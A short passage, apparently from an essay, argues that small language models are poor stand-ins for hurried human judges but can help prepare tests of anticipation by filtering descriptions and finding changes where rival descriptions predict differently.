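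A weaker judge would not solve the problem, because a small language model is not much like a person in a hurry. It might miss something anybody can see from the dials and still add two cosines correctly. Language models are therefore more useful for preparing a test of anticipation than for taking it. They can discard descriptions that even a judge able to calculate can't use, though pictures need separate treatment. They can also search thousands of possible changes for the ones where two rival descriptions give different predictions. People would then have to answer questions about those changes themselves, with ten seconds for each and no pencil.
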